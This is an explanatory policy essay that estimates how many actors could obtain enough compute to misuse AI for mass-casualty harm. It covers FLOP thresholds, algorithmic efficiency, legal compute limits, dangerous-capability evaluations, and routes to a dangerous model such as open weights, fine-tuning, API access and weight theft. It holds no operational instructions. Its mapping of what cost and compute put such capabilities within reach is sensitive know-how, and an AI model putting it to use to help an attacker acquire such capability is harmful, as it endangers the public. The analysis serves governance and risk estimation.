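# How many actors could obtain enough compute for catastrophic misuse of AI, and how the answer depends on algorithmic efficiency

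## What the estimate counts

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass casualties or comparably grave damage. One way to judge how likely it is starts by counting who has the means. Building the most capable AI models takes enormous amounts of compute (the computing resources that train or run a model), and few organisations can pay for the chips. If a model has to be about that large to help with, say, a biological attack, then the number of states, companies, groups and people who can get enough compute limits how many could build such a model. The limit loosens every year because chips get cheaper and developers learn to train equally good models with less compute.

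No published study gives an accepted number of actors who could obtain enough compute for catastrophic misuse of AI. Researchers have estimated how much compute a dangerous AI model would need, what that compute costs, who has the chips, and how fast the compute requirement falls. Combining these estimates requires a few definitions and one simple model.

### Terms

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one step of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, such as multiplying 2.5 by 0.3. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions page of the EU's AI Act, defines the term slightly more broadly to include assignments, in which a computer only stores such a number. FLOP measures the amount of work done, and FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second.

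Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model. During training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine its output, as it processes text split into short pieces called tokens. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) approximates training compute in the standard way, as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

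Inference compute is the FLOP needed to run the finished model. A single use takes very little compared with training, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that small models already run on a personal laptop. But each use adds to the total, so an actor who wants thousands of copies working at once still needs a lot of hardware.

Chips differ in speed, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip most widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can differ from these paper specifications, and the gap can be large for inference, where memory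 and the links between chips also matter. By an index that includes both, given in the listing of Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If one team uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that gets a certain score on an exam, and a later team gets the same score with 10²³, efficiency has risen tenfold. In practice, measurements of efficiency also include gains from better data.

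An actor is a state, company, group or person that decides for itself how to use compute. A cloud provider and a start-up that rents its chips are two actors. The start-up's forty engineers count as part of the start-up, but one who copies the model and leaves becomes a separate actor. Catastrophic misuse includes following a model's advice to make and release a pathogen that kills thousands. It doesn't include a gang automating credit-card fraud, or a developer's model doing great damage that nobody intended. It is up to each estimator to state the exact threshold, in deaths or dollars.

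### The comparison

With these terms the estimate fits on one line:

N(t) = the number of actors *a* for which C<sub>a</sub>(t) ≥ R(t)

Here C<sub>a</sub>(t) is the compute that actor *a* could obtain at time *t*, and R(t) is the compute that the dangerous capability requires at that time. C<sub>a</sub>(t) includes compute that the actor could use without owning it. A developer can run entirely on somebody else's chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute that developers use from the compute they own.

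The compute that actors can obtain and the compute they need both change over time. Actors can obtain more as budgets grow, a dollar buys more computation, and more chips become available to buy or rent. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The compute they need falls as algorithmic efficiency improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example, based on an older estimate of threefold progress a year, in which a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later. An actor that had 1,000 H100s throughout would therefore enter the count in 2024 without buying more chips.

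### From money to capability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the model that connects an actor's budget to what its AI can do. (Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) published a shorter version, without the equations, at the AAAI conference.) It has two steps. Hardware price-performance, f<sub>h</sub>, turns an investment of *i* dollars into a budget of *b* FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency, f<sub>a</sub>, turns that budget into a model with performance *p*:

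b = f<sub>h</sub>(i) and p = f<sub>a</sub>(b), so p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a model's error in predicting the next word. Capability means what the model can do in the world, such as writing working code. Performance rises smoothly, but a capability may appear rather abruptly once performance passes some level, which is why it makes sense to speak of a threshold.

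Price-performance and algorithmic efficiency both improve with time. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* illustrates the combined effect with an image classifier that reaches 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold. Over that period, price-performance doubled about every two years, a 4-fold improvement, and the compute needed for image classification halved every nine months, a reduction of about 40-fold. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 160, which roughly accounts for the fall in cost.

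The split matters for the count because cheaper hardware increases the compute an actor can obtain, on the left of the inequality, while better algorithms reduce the compute required, on the right. The falling *cost* of a capability already includes the effect of cheaper hardware, so adding hardware progress to that figure counts it twice.

The access effect and the performance effect both follow from the formula. The smallest investment that reaches p*, the performance a dangerous capability needs, falls each year because more money buys more performance and the same money buys more of it each year. This is the access effect, in which more actors can afford a fixed capability. The performance effect is that a fixed investment yields higher performance each year for everybody, including the actors at the top. On a graph of performance against investment, both effects are the same shift of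 the curve, read leftwards for access and upwards for performance.

Pilz and colleagues follow three actors through four points in time. One is a large investor who spends heavily to advance the frontier. The secondary actor, perhaps a company that builds AI into its products, can make a significant investment but isn't trying to lead. The last is an individual with a very limited budget. At t = 0 none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". At t = 1 the large investor can. At t = 2 the secondary actor can, and at t = 3 so can the individual. Meanwhile the large investor has not stood still. In the version with dangerous capabilities, it has already reached a more dangerous capability Y by the time the secondary actor gets to X. So the count for X runs 0, 1, 2, 3, while the count for Y has only just left zero, and a number of actors means nothing until one says which capability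 it refers to. (The interval between the leader's arrival and everyone else's is also the time that defenders have to prepare.)

The paper puts no figures on this, but it is easy to try some. Say the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor *g* each year. An actor whose budget is *k* times smaller than the leader's then arrives later by

delay = ln k / ln g

If hardware price-performance doubles every two years and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, *g* is about 4.2. If X costs $5 billion at the start and the three actors have $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000, they can afford it after about 1.1, 4.3 and 7.5 years. Each hundredfold drop in budget adds a little over three years. These budgets are invented, but as long as costs fall exponentially, the delay grows with the logarithm of the budget gap, so even a vastly poorer actor is delayed only moderately.

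### Does the leader's advantage matter?

The performance effect suggests that big spenders stay ahead, but *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that returns to compute diminish so strongly that even companies whose spending grows exponentially faster will end up with little advantage. A follow-up from an overlapping team, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), considerably qualifies this. An actor with a constant budget sees its effective compute grow as (g<sub>a</sub>g<sub>h</sub>)<sup>t</sup>, from algorithms and hardware alone, while a frontier developer's grows as (g<sub>i</sub>g<sub>a</sub>g<sub>h</sub>)<sup>t</sup>, where g<sub>i</sub> is the growth of its own investment in compute. Whether the gap in *results* closes depends on the measure. On any bounded scale, such as a test score out of 100, it eventually closes.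 On an unbounded scale it closes, under mild conditions, only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is effective compute, and log log C itself grows very slowly. The length of task that a model can complete grows much faster than that, so the gap in task length persists.

Most of this doesn't matter when counting actors above a fixed threshold, because the small actor's effective compute grows without limit whatever g<sub>i</sub> is, so it eventually crosses any fixed line. In chess, for example, the strongest engines keep improving, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. Fogelson and colleagues think some dangerous capabilities also have a fixed threshold, such as guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Other capabilities may not have one, because there is no natural ceiling on the number of targets an attacker can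 hit or the speed of an attack against defenders who are adapting, and an attacker with year-old capabilities may face current defences. A fixed threshold therefore seems to fit biological misuse better than cyberattacks.

### The assumptions

In the three-actor example, Pilz and colleagues assume that each actor's investment stays constant, that all actors have equal access to improvements in hardware and algorithms, and that nobody can use a model somebody else trained. They state these simplifications and later relax them. The example also depends on there being enough training data and on the actor having the skill to turn compute into a working model.

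The assumption of constant investment is false for the leading developers. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. This growth in spending makes a dangerous capability first appear sooner, but it does not delay the followers. Cheaper training can also increase investment. If AI is what economists call a gross substitute for other goods, companies respond to cheaper training by shifting more of their spending towards it, as Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* explains. A fall in R then raises C, so the two sides of the inequality are not independent.

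The assumption of equal access has the most evidence against it. Mertens and colleagues compared 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on one broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They separated the effect of compute from progress shared across the field and from each developer's own advantage. Shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective. The differences between developers were larger, up to 61-fold among smaller models. Even within a single company, some models used compute more than 40 times as efficiently as others. At the illustrative rate above, a 61-fold disadvantage would mean a delay of nearly three years.

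So R should carry a subscript too, because each actor has its own requirement, R<sub>a</sub>(t). The major developers in the data all did better than the average small one, which suggests that a threshold based on a leading company's methods will count too many actors. But when Mertens and colleagues included the small developers, the least compute that sufficed for a modest score was far lower than among the major ones alone. Part of a developer's advantage may also come from a stronger "teacher" model used in training, and the formula leaves out the teacher's own compute.

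Secrecy has made access to algorithmic advances less equal than it used to be. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. Published advances also don't help everyone equally. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes innovations that help at any scale from those that help disproportionately at high compute, which are less useful to actors with little compute. Both factors slow the spread of advances but don't stop it as long as some progress is shared.

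Data and skill also limit who can train a model. Good training data can be scarce in specialised fields, even for actors with ample compute, and a large training run is a difficult engineering project that needs talented people. A count of actors with enough compute is therefore an upper bound on the number who could train the model themselves.

The estimate is an upper bound only for large general-purpose models. Training AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological design tools could play a crucial role in weapons development. A compute threshold set for chatbots would miss these tools.

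### Four ways to get a dangerous model

The remaining assumption, that actors have only the models they train themselves, is the least accurate. An actor can get a dangerous model in four ways, which require vastly different amounts of compute.

An actor can train the model, which takes the full R(t) on chips it owns or rents from a cloud company, along with the data and the skill.

An actor can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are available for anyone to download and run, and adapt it. Meta released Llama 2 this way in July 2023. Once a developer releases the parameters, it can't take them back. The developer has already paid for the original training, which is usually by far the largest expense. The actor then needs inference compute and perhaps some fine-tuning, a short additional round of training that can teach a generally capable model a particular dangerous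 task.

An actor can rent access to a model that stays on the developer's machines, usually through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The actor then needs practically no compute of its own, whereas renting chips is a way to obtain compute for training. The developer can hinder the actor by adding safeguards and cutting customers off, though some developers also let customers fine-tune.

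An actor can also steal a model's parameters. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, nation-states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A thief needs hardware to run the model, as someone who downloads an open-weight model does, but the stolen model may be far more capable than any open-weight one. The scarce resource for theft is the ability to break in, or an insider.

The inequality can still be used for each route, with a different R for each. The number that matters is how many actors can succeed by at least one route. Adding the four counts could overstate that number, because the same government might well succeed by all four.

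An estimator who accepts this framework works in roughly the following order:

1. Choose a harm and a capability that would help to cause it, and translate the capability into an amount of training compute.
2. Convert that amount into chips, money and time.
3. Count the actors who can obtain that much today.
4. Project the count forward against a fixed threshold, as budgets and chip supplies grow.
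5. Choose a rate at which algorithmic progress lowers the threshold itself.
6. Vary the rate and see how far the count moves.
7. Bring in the actors who don't need to train anything, because they can download, rent or steal.
8. Ask how many of the actors who could cause the harm would try, and how many of those would succeed.

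## Setting a compute threshold for a catastrophic harm

The number of actors depends on R, the compute that a dangerous capability requires, and nobody has measured R directly. Researchers have worked out in some detail how to identify the capability needed to cause a given harm, but they are still largely guessing how much compute that capability requires.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, provide an existing cut-off for catastrophic harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as classing a risk as catastrophic if it could materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage.

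Under California's law, the harm has to come from a single incident. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024 across 859,532 complaints, an average of about $19,000 each. Losses from online fraud can therefore exceed a billion dollars every year without any single incident qualifying as a catastrophe.

Fifty casualties is also a low threshold compared with those some developers use. The higher of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concerns damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A model that could help somebody kill fifty people might be much less capable than one that could help design a pathogen worse than any in recent history, so estimates of R can differ greatly depending on how "catastrophic" is defined.

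### From the harm to a capability

Some industries put a number on acceptable risk. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may happen at most once in a billion flight hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider similar limits for AI, such as a rule that a system must not raise the likelihood of some attack by more than a given number of percentage points. They think this approach is the most principled, but that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine decisions. They recommend that companies use the acceptable risk to help choose a *capability threshold*, the level of capability at which a model needs extra safeguards, and then test models against it. They would use compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, because it is easy to measure early but is a very imperfect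 proxy for risk.

Anterola and colleagues put the risk into a formula. For each way of doing harm, such as ransomware or the release of a known pathogen, the expected harm per year is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it.

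An estimator can also run the formula backwards. If N and h stay fixed and society tolerates at most H<sub>max</sub> of added expected harm per year, the largest acceptable increase in the chance of success is

ΔP = H<sub>max</sub> / (N × h)

Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and the limit on the deaths an AI model may add is one expected death per year. The model can then raise each group's chance of success by at most one in 10,000. The numbers are invented, but they show that when the harm is large, even a small increase in the chance of success can exceed the limit.

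Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to cyberattacks, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range: $100 billion to $1 trillion). They calculate that making a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview available to anyone through a public API would add about $67.9 billion a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public API gives them.

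They describe their inputs as illustrative and stand behind only the finding that public access would add more than a billion dollars, which holds across the whole range of estimates for the cost of cybercrime. They also acknowledge comparing a yearly total with a legal limit for a single incident. Nearly three quarters of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, which cause the many small losses that a count of catastrophic misuse leaves out. The remaining $18 billion or so comes from more skilled attackers, but it is also a sum over many attacks.

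They don't give a number for biological weapons because the evidence is too thin. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. Language models help mainly with information, while several stages depend on materials and hands-on skill. If a novice has a 20% chance of getting the planning right and a 1% chance of getting through everything after it, a model that makes the planning certain to succeed raises the overall chance from 0.2% to 1%. Of every 100 attempts, 99 would still fail, but the increase of 0.8 percentage points is 80 times the limit in the invented example above. Simple multiplication can understate the danger, because an attacker who has several ways to get through a stage needs only one of them to work.

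### Anchoring on a model that showed the capability

Once the estimator has chosen a capability, the most direct way to get a FLOP figure is to find the first model that has it and look up that model's training compute. Developers and government institutes now test for dangerous capabilities, so finding the model is sometimes possible.

Cyberattack is the clearest case. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and finished none of its ten attempts. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview finished six. Anterola and colleagues propose the first full completion as a minimum threshold, because no model from before 2026 had managed one.

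The companies' declarations are less consistent than the test results. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in cyber capability, a level that includes automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic declared nothing comparable for it because the company's policy no longer contained a cyber threshold. An estimate based only on declarations would therefore have used GPT-5.5, the weaker model.

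It's hard even to say which model was the first that could give dangerous help with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower threshold, which is significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. It maintained that judgement for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI treated GPT-5 and later GPT-5.5 as High, its level for models that meaningfully help novices create known threats. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's comparable level.

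The developers made the positive declarations as precautions. OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met the threshold. In discussing Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold, and that many models already meet the wording of the higher one if it is read very literally. It plans to change that wording. So the first model with the capability may have been Opus 4 or an earlier model that nobody tested as carefully, or possibly no model had it by April 2026.

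The second half of the method fails because the companies don't publish the training compute of these models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that this is true of many models and uses outside estimates instead.

Even an exact figure would apply to only one way of using the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. The amount of inference compute matters too. On the 32-step network attack, models did up to 59% better when testers let them produce 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference compute could make a model below a training threshold as capable as models above it.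 This effect probably has a limit, since the same paper doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference compute.

Anchoring probably also gives a figure that is too high. A commercial developer trains a model for a wide range of tasks, and the model gains the dangerous capability as a by-product. Someone who wanted only that capability might need less compute.

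### Working back from benchmark scores

An estimator who has no suitable model to use as a reference might try to predict how much training compute the capability will require. Developers make a similar prediction with scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's error in predicting text. They use a few small training runs to forecast the error of a much larger one. The estimator would also have to predict a benchmark score from the error, and then a real-world capability from the score.

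The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* why scaling laws don't yield a reliable number. They predict a model's prediction error, which doesn't by itself show what the model can do, and benchmarks that match what a model can do in practice are notoriously difficult to make. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

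The network attack shows that a score can be only loosely related to a capability. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack three times as often as GPT-5.5, although both completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. An estimator who had only the average would have considered the two models equally dangerous. Some of the difference in completion may be chance, because two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

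GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic, for example, appeared abruptly. Its early, smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think all-or-nothing scoring produces such jumps, and that giving credit for nearly correct answers would show steady improvement. They may well be right, but this is only partly reassuring. An attack that almost works may do no harm, so the ability to cause harm could still appear abruptly.

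Small mistakes about the score also become large mistakes about compute. If a score rises by *s* points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the estimator misjudges the dangerous score by *e* points, the FLOP figure will be wrong by a factor of

10<sup>e/s</sup>

On a test where the score rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a 10-point mistake makes the threshold wrong by a factor of 10, or by a factor of 100 if the score rises only 5 points.

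All this assumes that every developer uses compute equally efficiently, which they don't. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) gives several examples of small models outperforming much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. These examples are slightly weaker evidence than they look, because training compute also depends on the amount of training text, and a developer can train a small model on a great deal of it. Still, Mertens and colleagues also measured differences in efficiency between developers, of up to 61-fold.

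### Starting from a level believed to be safe

Another approach is to set the limit somewhere below a model that seems safe, without trying to locate the point where models become dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute does this in its draft agreement. Anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to declare it, get approval and accept monitoring. The agreement would ban post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP, and all training above 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, including larger ones.

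These limits are very low. The institute estimates that training the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limits would have prohibited both runs. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars.

The threshold is so low mainly because, according to the institute, nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. The institute doesn't consider current frontier models dangerous in that sense, but it thinks they might be close. It also expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as an older estimate has it, the threshold needs a margin of three to nine times just to cover that delay. The institute believes the real rate is faster.

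A higher threshold would, however, be easier to enforce. Inspectors would notice 100,000 chips working on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP far more easily than 1,000 chips working on one of 10²⁴, but the institute gave this little weight. A cluster of 16 H100s, the size at which monitoring would begin, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The lower limit of 10²² is high enough that hobbyists shouldn't cross it by accident.

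The institute doesn't calculate its margin, but a similar one can be calculated. Heim and Koessler suggest that a regulator could leave a buffer of about tenfold for future improvements in post-training. Two years of threefold annual progress multiplies that by nine, giving a margin of 90. Dividing 10²⁶ by 90 gives roughly 10²⁴.

One commenter on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post pointed out that the limits are far below the thresholds in EU and Californian law, and warned that the proposal might meet resistance as a result. The commenter also thought that regulators who keep revising their own rules could instead lead people to want a stricter halt, and suspected that legislators had chosen their figures for political feasibility rather than safety. The institute agreed with that suspicion. Another commenter made a more serious objection and argued that if someone could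 build a superintelligence with 10²⁰ FLOP, which is about 27 hours on one H100, no inspectorate could enforce the limit, so a sensible plan shouldn't depend on enforcing it. The institute concedes part of this, since it calls its own limit a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to build a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts.

The institute is worried about superintelligence, but a model that is safe in that respect could still help somebody make a weapon. Its limit also errs on the side of caution, which makes it a poor estimate of R for counting actors, because many of those who can obtain 10²⁴ FLOP might only be able to train something harmless. It is better to treat such a figure as the bottom of a wide range and the training compute of the first model with the capability as the top.

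### The thresholds in law

Legislators have also chosen compute thresholds, which are tempting to borrow because they are precise and official.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What it requires of developers above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Law; the Commission can change the figure |
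| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, including fine-tuning | Follow their own safety framework | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Mitigate catastrophic risks | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | Revoked in 2025 |
| The same order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | The same reports | Revoked in 2025 |

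Nobody derived any of these figures by measuring when models become able to cause a catastrophe. Hooker found no justification in any of the policies she examined for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number. The California and New York laws each define catastrophe and include a FLOP figure, but no calculation connects the fifty casualties to the 10²⁶.

The figures make more sense as ways of choosing which developers a rule covers. The EU's Act targets models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and 10²⁵ FLOP was roughly where the frontier began in mid-2024. A model above that threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer can try to show that it doesn't. The American order was meant to give the government advance notice of models larger than any that existed. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. California's law penalises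 a developer for breaking its own safety framework, so its threshold determines which developers must have one.

Regulators may also move a legal threshold for reasons unrelated to danger. Under the EU's Act, the Commission must consider both better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler point out that the reference to hardware is ambiguous and may reflect a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips only change who can afford a model of that size. Regulators might still raise the threshold to reduce paperwork for small companies and themselves, particularly if 165 models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects. Algorithmic progress would meanwhile lower R, so an estimator who used the legal threshold as R could report a fall in the number of dangerous actors while the number was actually rising.

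### Small and specialised models

Every threshold so far assumes that only large models are dangerous. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, tested this assumption for several kinds of online harm. He collected benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given middling score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then took historical cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes, divided each into tasks such as writing posts or generating images, and measured the compute an AI model would need to carry them out. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

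Most of the simulated campaigns could run on a single older data-centre chip or a high-end Apple computer. Ten of the older chips, Nvidia V100s that cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more compute than his upper estimate for any campaign. He also found that ordinary research and business uses of AI need more compute than the attacks. One typical biomedical experiment uses enough compute to produce hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic text, images or audio, so a threshold low enough to stop the attacks would also stop the research.

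This is strong evidence that almost anyone could use AI for some kinds of harm, but those harms mostly fall short of a catastrophe as the state laws define it. One of the cases Puri simulated, a disinformation campaign around the Brexit referendum, consisted of about 50,000 to 100,000 posts. He measured the compute needed to run models that somebody else had trained. He acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size can carry out such campaigns successfully. He also says that an attacker might design a deadly pathogen with minimal compute, but he didn't test biological attacks.

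The better evidence on biology concerns specialised tools. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that biological AI tools generally take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models. AlphaFold took far less than is typical even for these tools, at about 10²⁰ FLOP. A tool that predicts protein shapes doesn't need to learn unrelated subjects such as law or programming. Its abilities also depend more on data quality, and researchers haven't established scaling laws for such tools as well as they have for language models. More compute may therefore not make these tools much more dangerous, in which case a FLOP threshold for them would have little meaning at any level.

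A case from chemistry shows how little effort it can take to misuse such a tool. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design program, to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Some were known chemical weapons, and the program predicted that some of the new ones would be at least as deadly.

These were only designs, and somebody would still have had to make the substances. Anterola and colleagues draw a similar distinction for biology, where design tools mostly help with enhancing a pathogen and chatbots mostly help with planning and background knowledge. A design tool is therefore most useful to people who already have a laboratory and the skills to use it. R for specialised tools may be so low that almost anyone has enough compute, but far fewer people have the other skills needed. A novice who needs guidance at every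 step probably still needs a general model, so a compute threshold in the usual range remains relevant for that kind of attacker.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, because small models have performed well and developers can improve models after training. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so she sees no way to tell whether a regulator has picked the right number. The rules also leave it unclear exactly which operations count towards the total, so developers could stay under the limit by choosing which ones to count. She would replace the fixed threshold with one that is automatically reset each year to a percentile of the compute used for newly released models, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

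Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They call training compute a very crude proxy for risk because compute correlates only imperfectly with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. But they argue that Hooker misunderstands the purpose of thresholds. They think regulators should use a threshold as a first filter to choose which models to examine, and tests of those models should then determine which safeguards they need. Compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training, when the model's capabilities can't yet be tested, and outsiders can check it. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts small companies.

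*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for light duties such as registration. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the company only has to do a little extra paperwork.

As an argument about regulation this seems right­, because a filter can afford to catch too much when a second, better test follows.

If R is ten times too low, a count of actors will include everyone who can afford that much compute, with no second test to exclude those whose models are harmless. Hooker's doubts about the number therefore matter more for an estimate of N than for the laws she wrote about. Her remedy, a threshold that moves with each year's models, doesn't suit this estimate either, because it follows the frontier, while the compute needed for a fixed capability falls.

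Heim and Koessler observe that, for a given architecture and training method, a developer who uses less compute generally gets a less capable model, and this does carry over. An actor can't shrink a training run to a hundredth of its size and expect the same result without better methods or data. This justifies including R in the inequality but doesn't determine its value.

### A running example

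We assume that a dangerous capability first appears in a general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is about the amount Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, which was its largest published estimate of training compute as of September 2025. Nobody has shown that Grok 4, or any other model of that size, can help cause a catastrophe.

The figure is convenient because at the start only an actor able to match the largest known training run can reach the capability, which makes it easy to follow how others gain it as costs fall. It is 5 times the threshold in the American state laws, 50 times the EU's and 500 times the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's ban.

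The true threshold could be lower or higher than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If Claude Opus 4 could give novices significant help with biological weapons, and Anthropic trained it with less compute than Grok 4, then 5 × 10²⁶ is too high for that harm. Outsiders can't check either condition. For a specialised biological tool, the hundredfold difference would suggest a figure nearer 5 × 10²⁴. A capability that no existing model has, such as designing a pathogen far worse than COVID-19, could take 5 × 10²⁷ or more.

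## Converting the threshold into chips, money and time

A threshold in FLOP doesn't show who can reach it until somebody converts it into chips and dollars. The conversion fits on one line:

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Dividing the threshold by the work one chip does in an hour gives the chip-hours needed, and multiplying that by the hourly rent per chip gives the cost. Denain and Wu (2026) price AI companies' training runs this way in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

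### The factors

An actor can make up for having fewer chips by running them for longer. In theory, a hundred chips running for ten days do as much computation as a thousand chips running for one day. In practice, larger clusters lose more time to faults and to communication between chips.

Peak FLOP/s is the speed a chip would reach if it computed without interruption. It depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which rounds to 10¹⁵, and at about twice that on 8-bit numbers. Shorter numbers also take less memory and move faster between chips, but they introduce rounding errors. Developers usually keep the most sensitive steps at higher precision, so the real gain from 8-bit training is less than twofold. Denain and Wu use a peak of about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 8-bit training.

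Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak computing speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Chips lose most of the rest waiting for data from memory or from each other. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main part of training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a measured 39% to 42%, but for small models on at most 160 chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, assumes 50% with 8-bit arithmetic. The 40% usually assumed for 16-bit arithmetic is therefore attainable, though a little generous for a newcomer.

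### The cost of a training run

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, an H100 does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of useful work in an hour.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 694,000 | 290 | $1.4 million | $2.0 million |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 2,900 | $14 million | $20 million |
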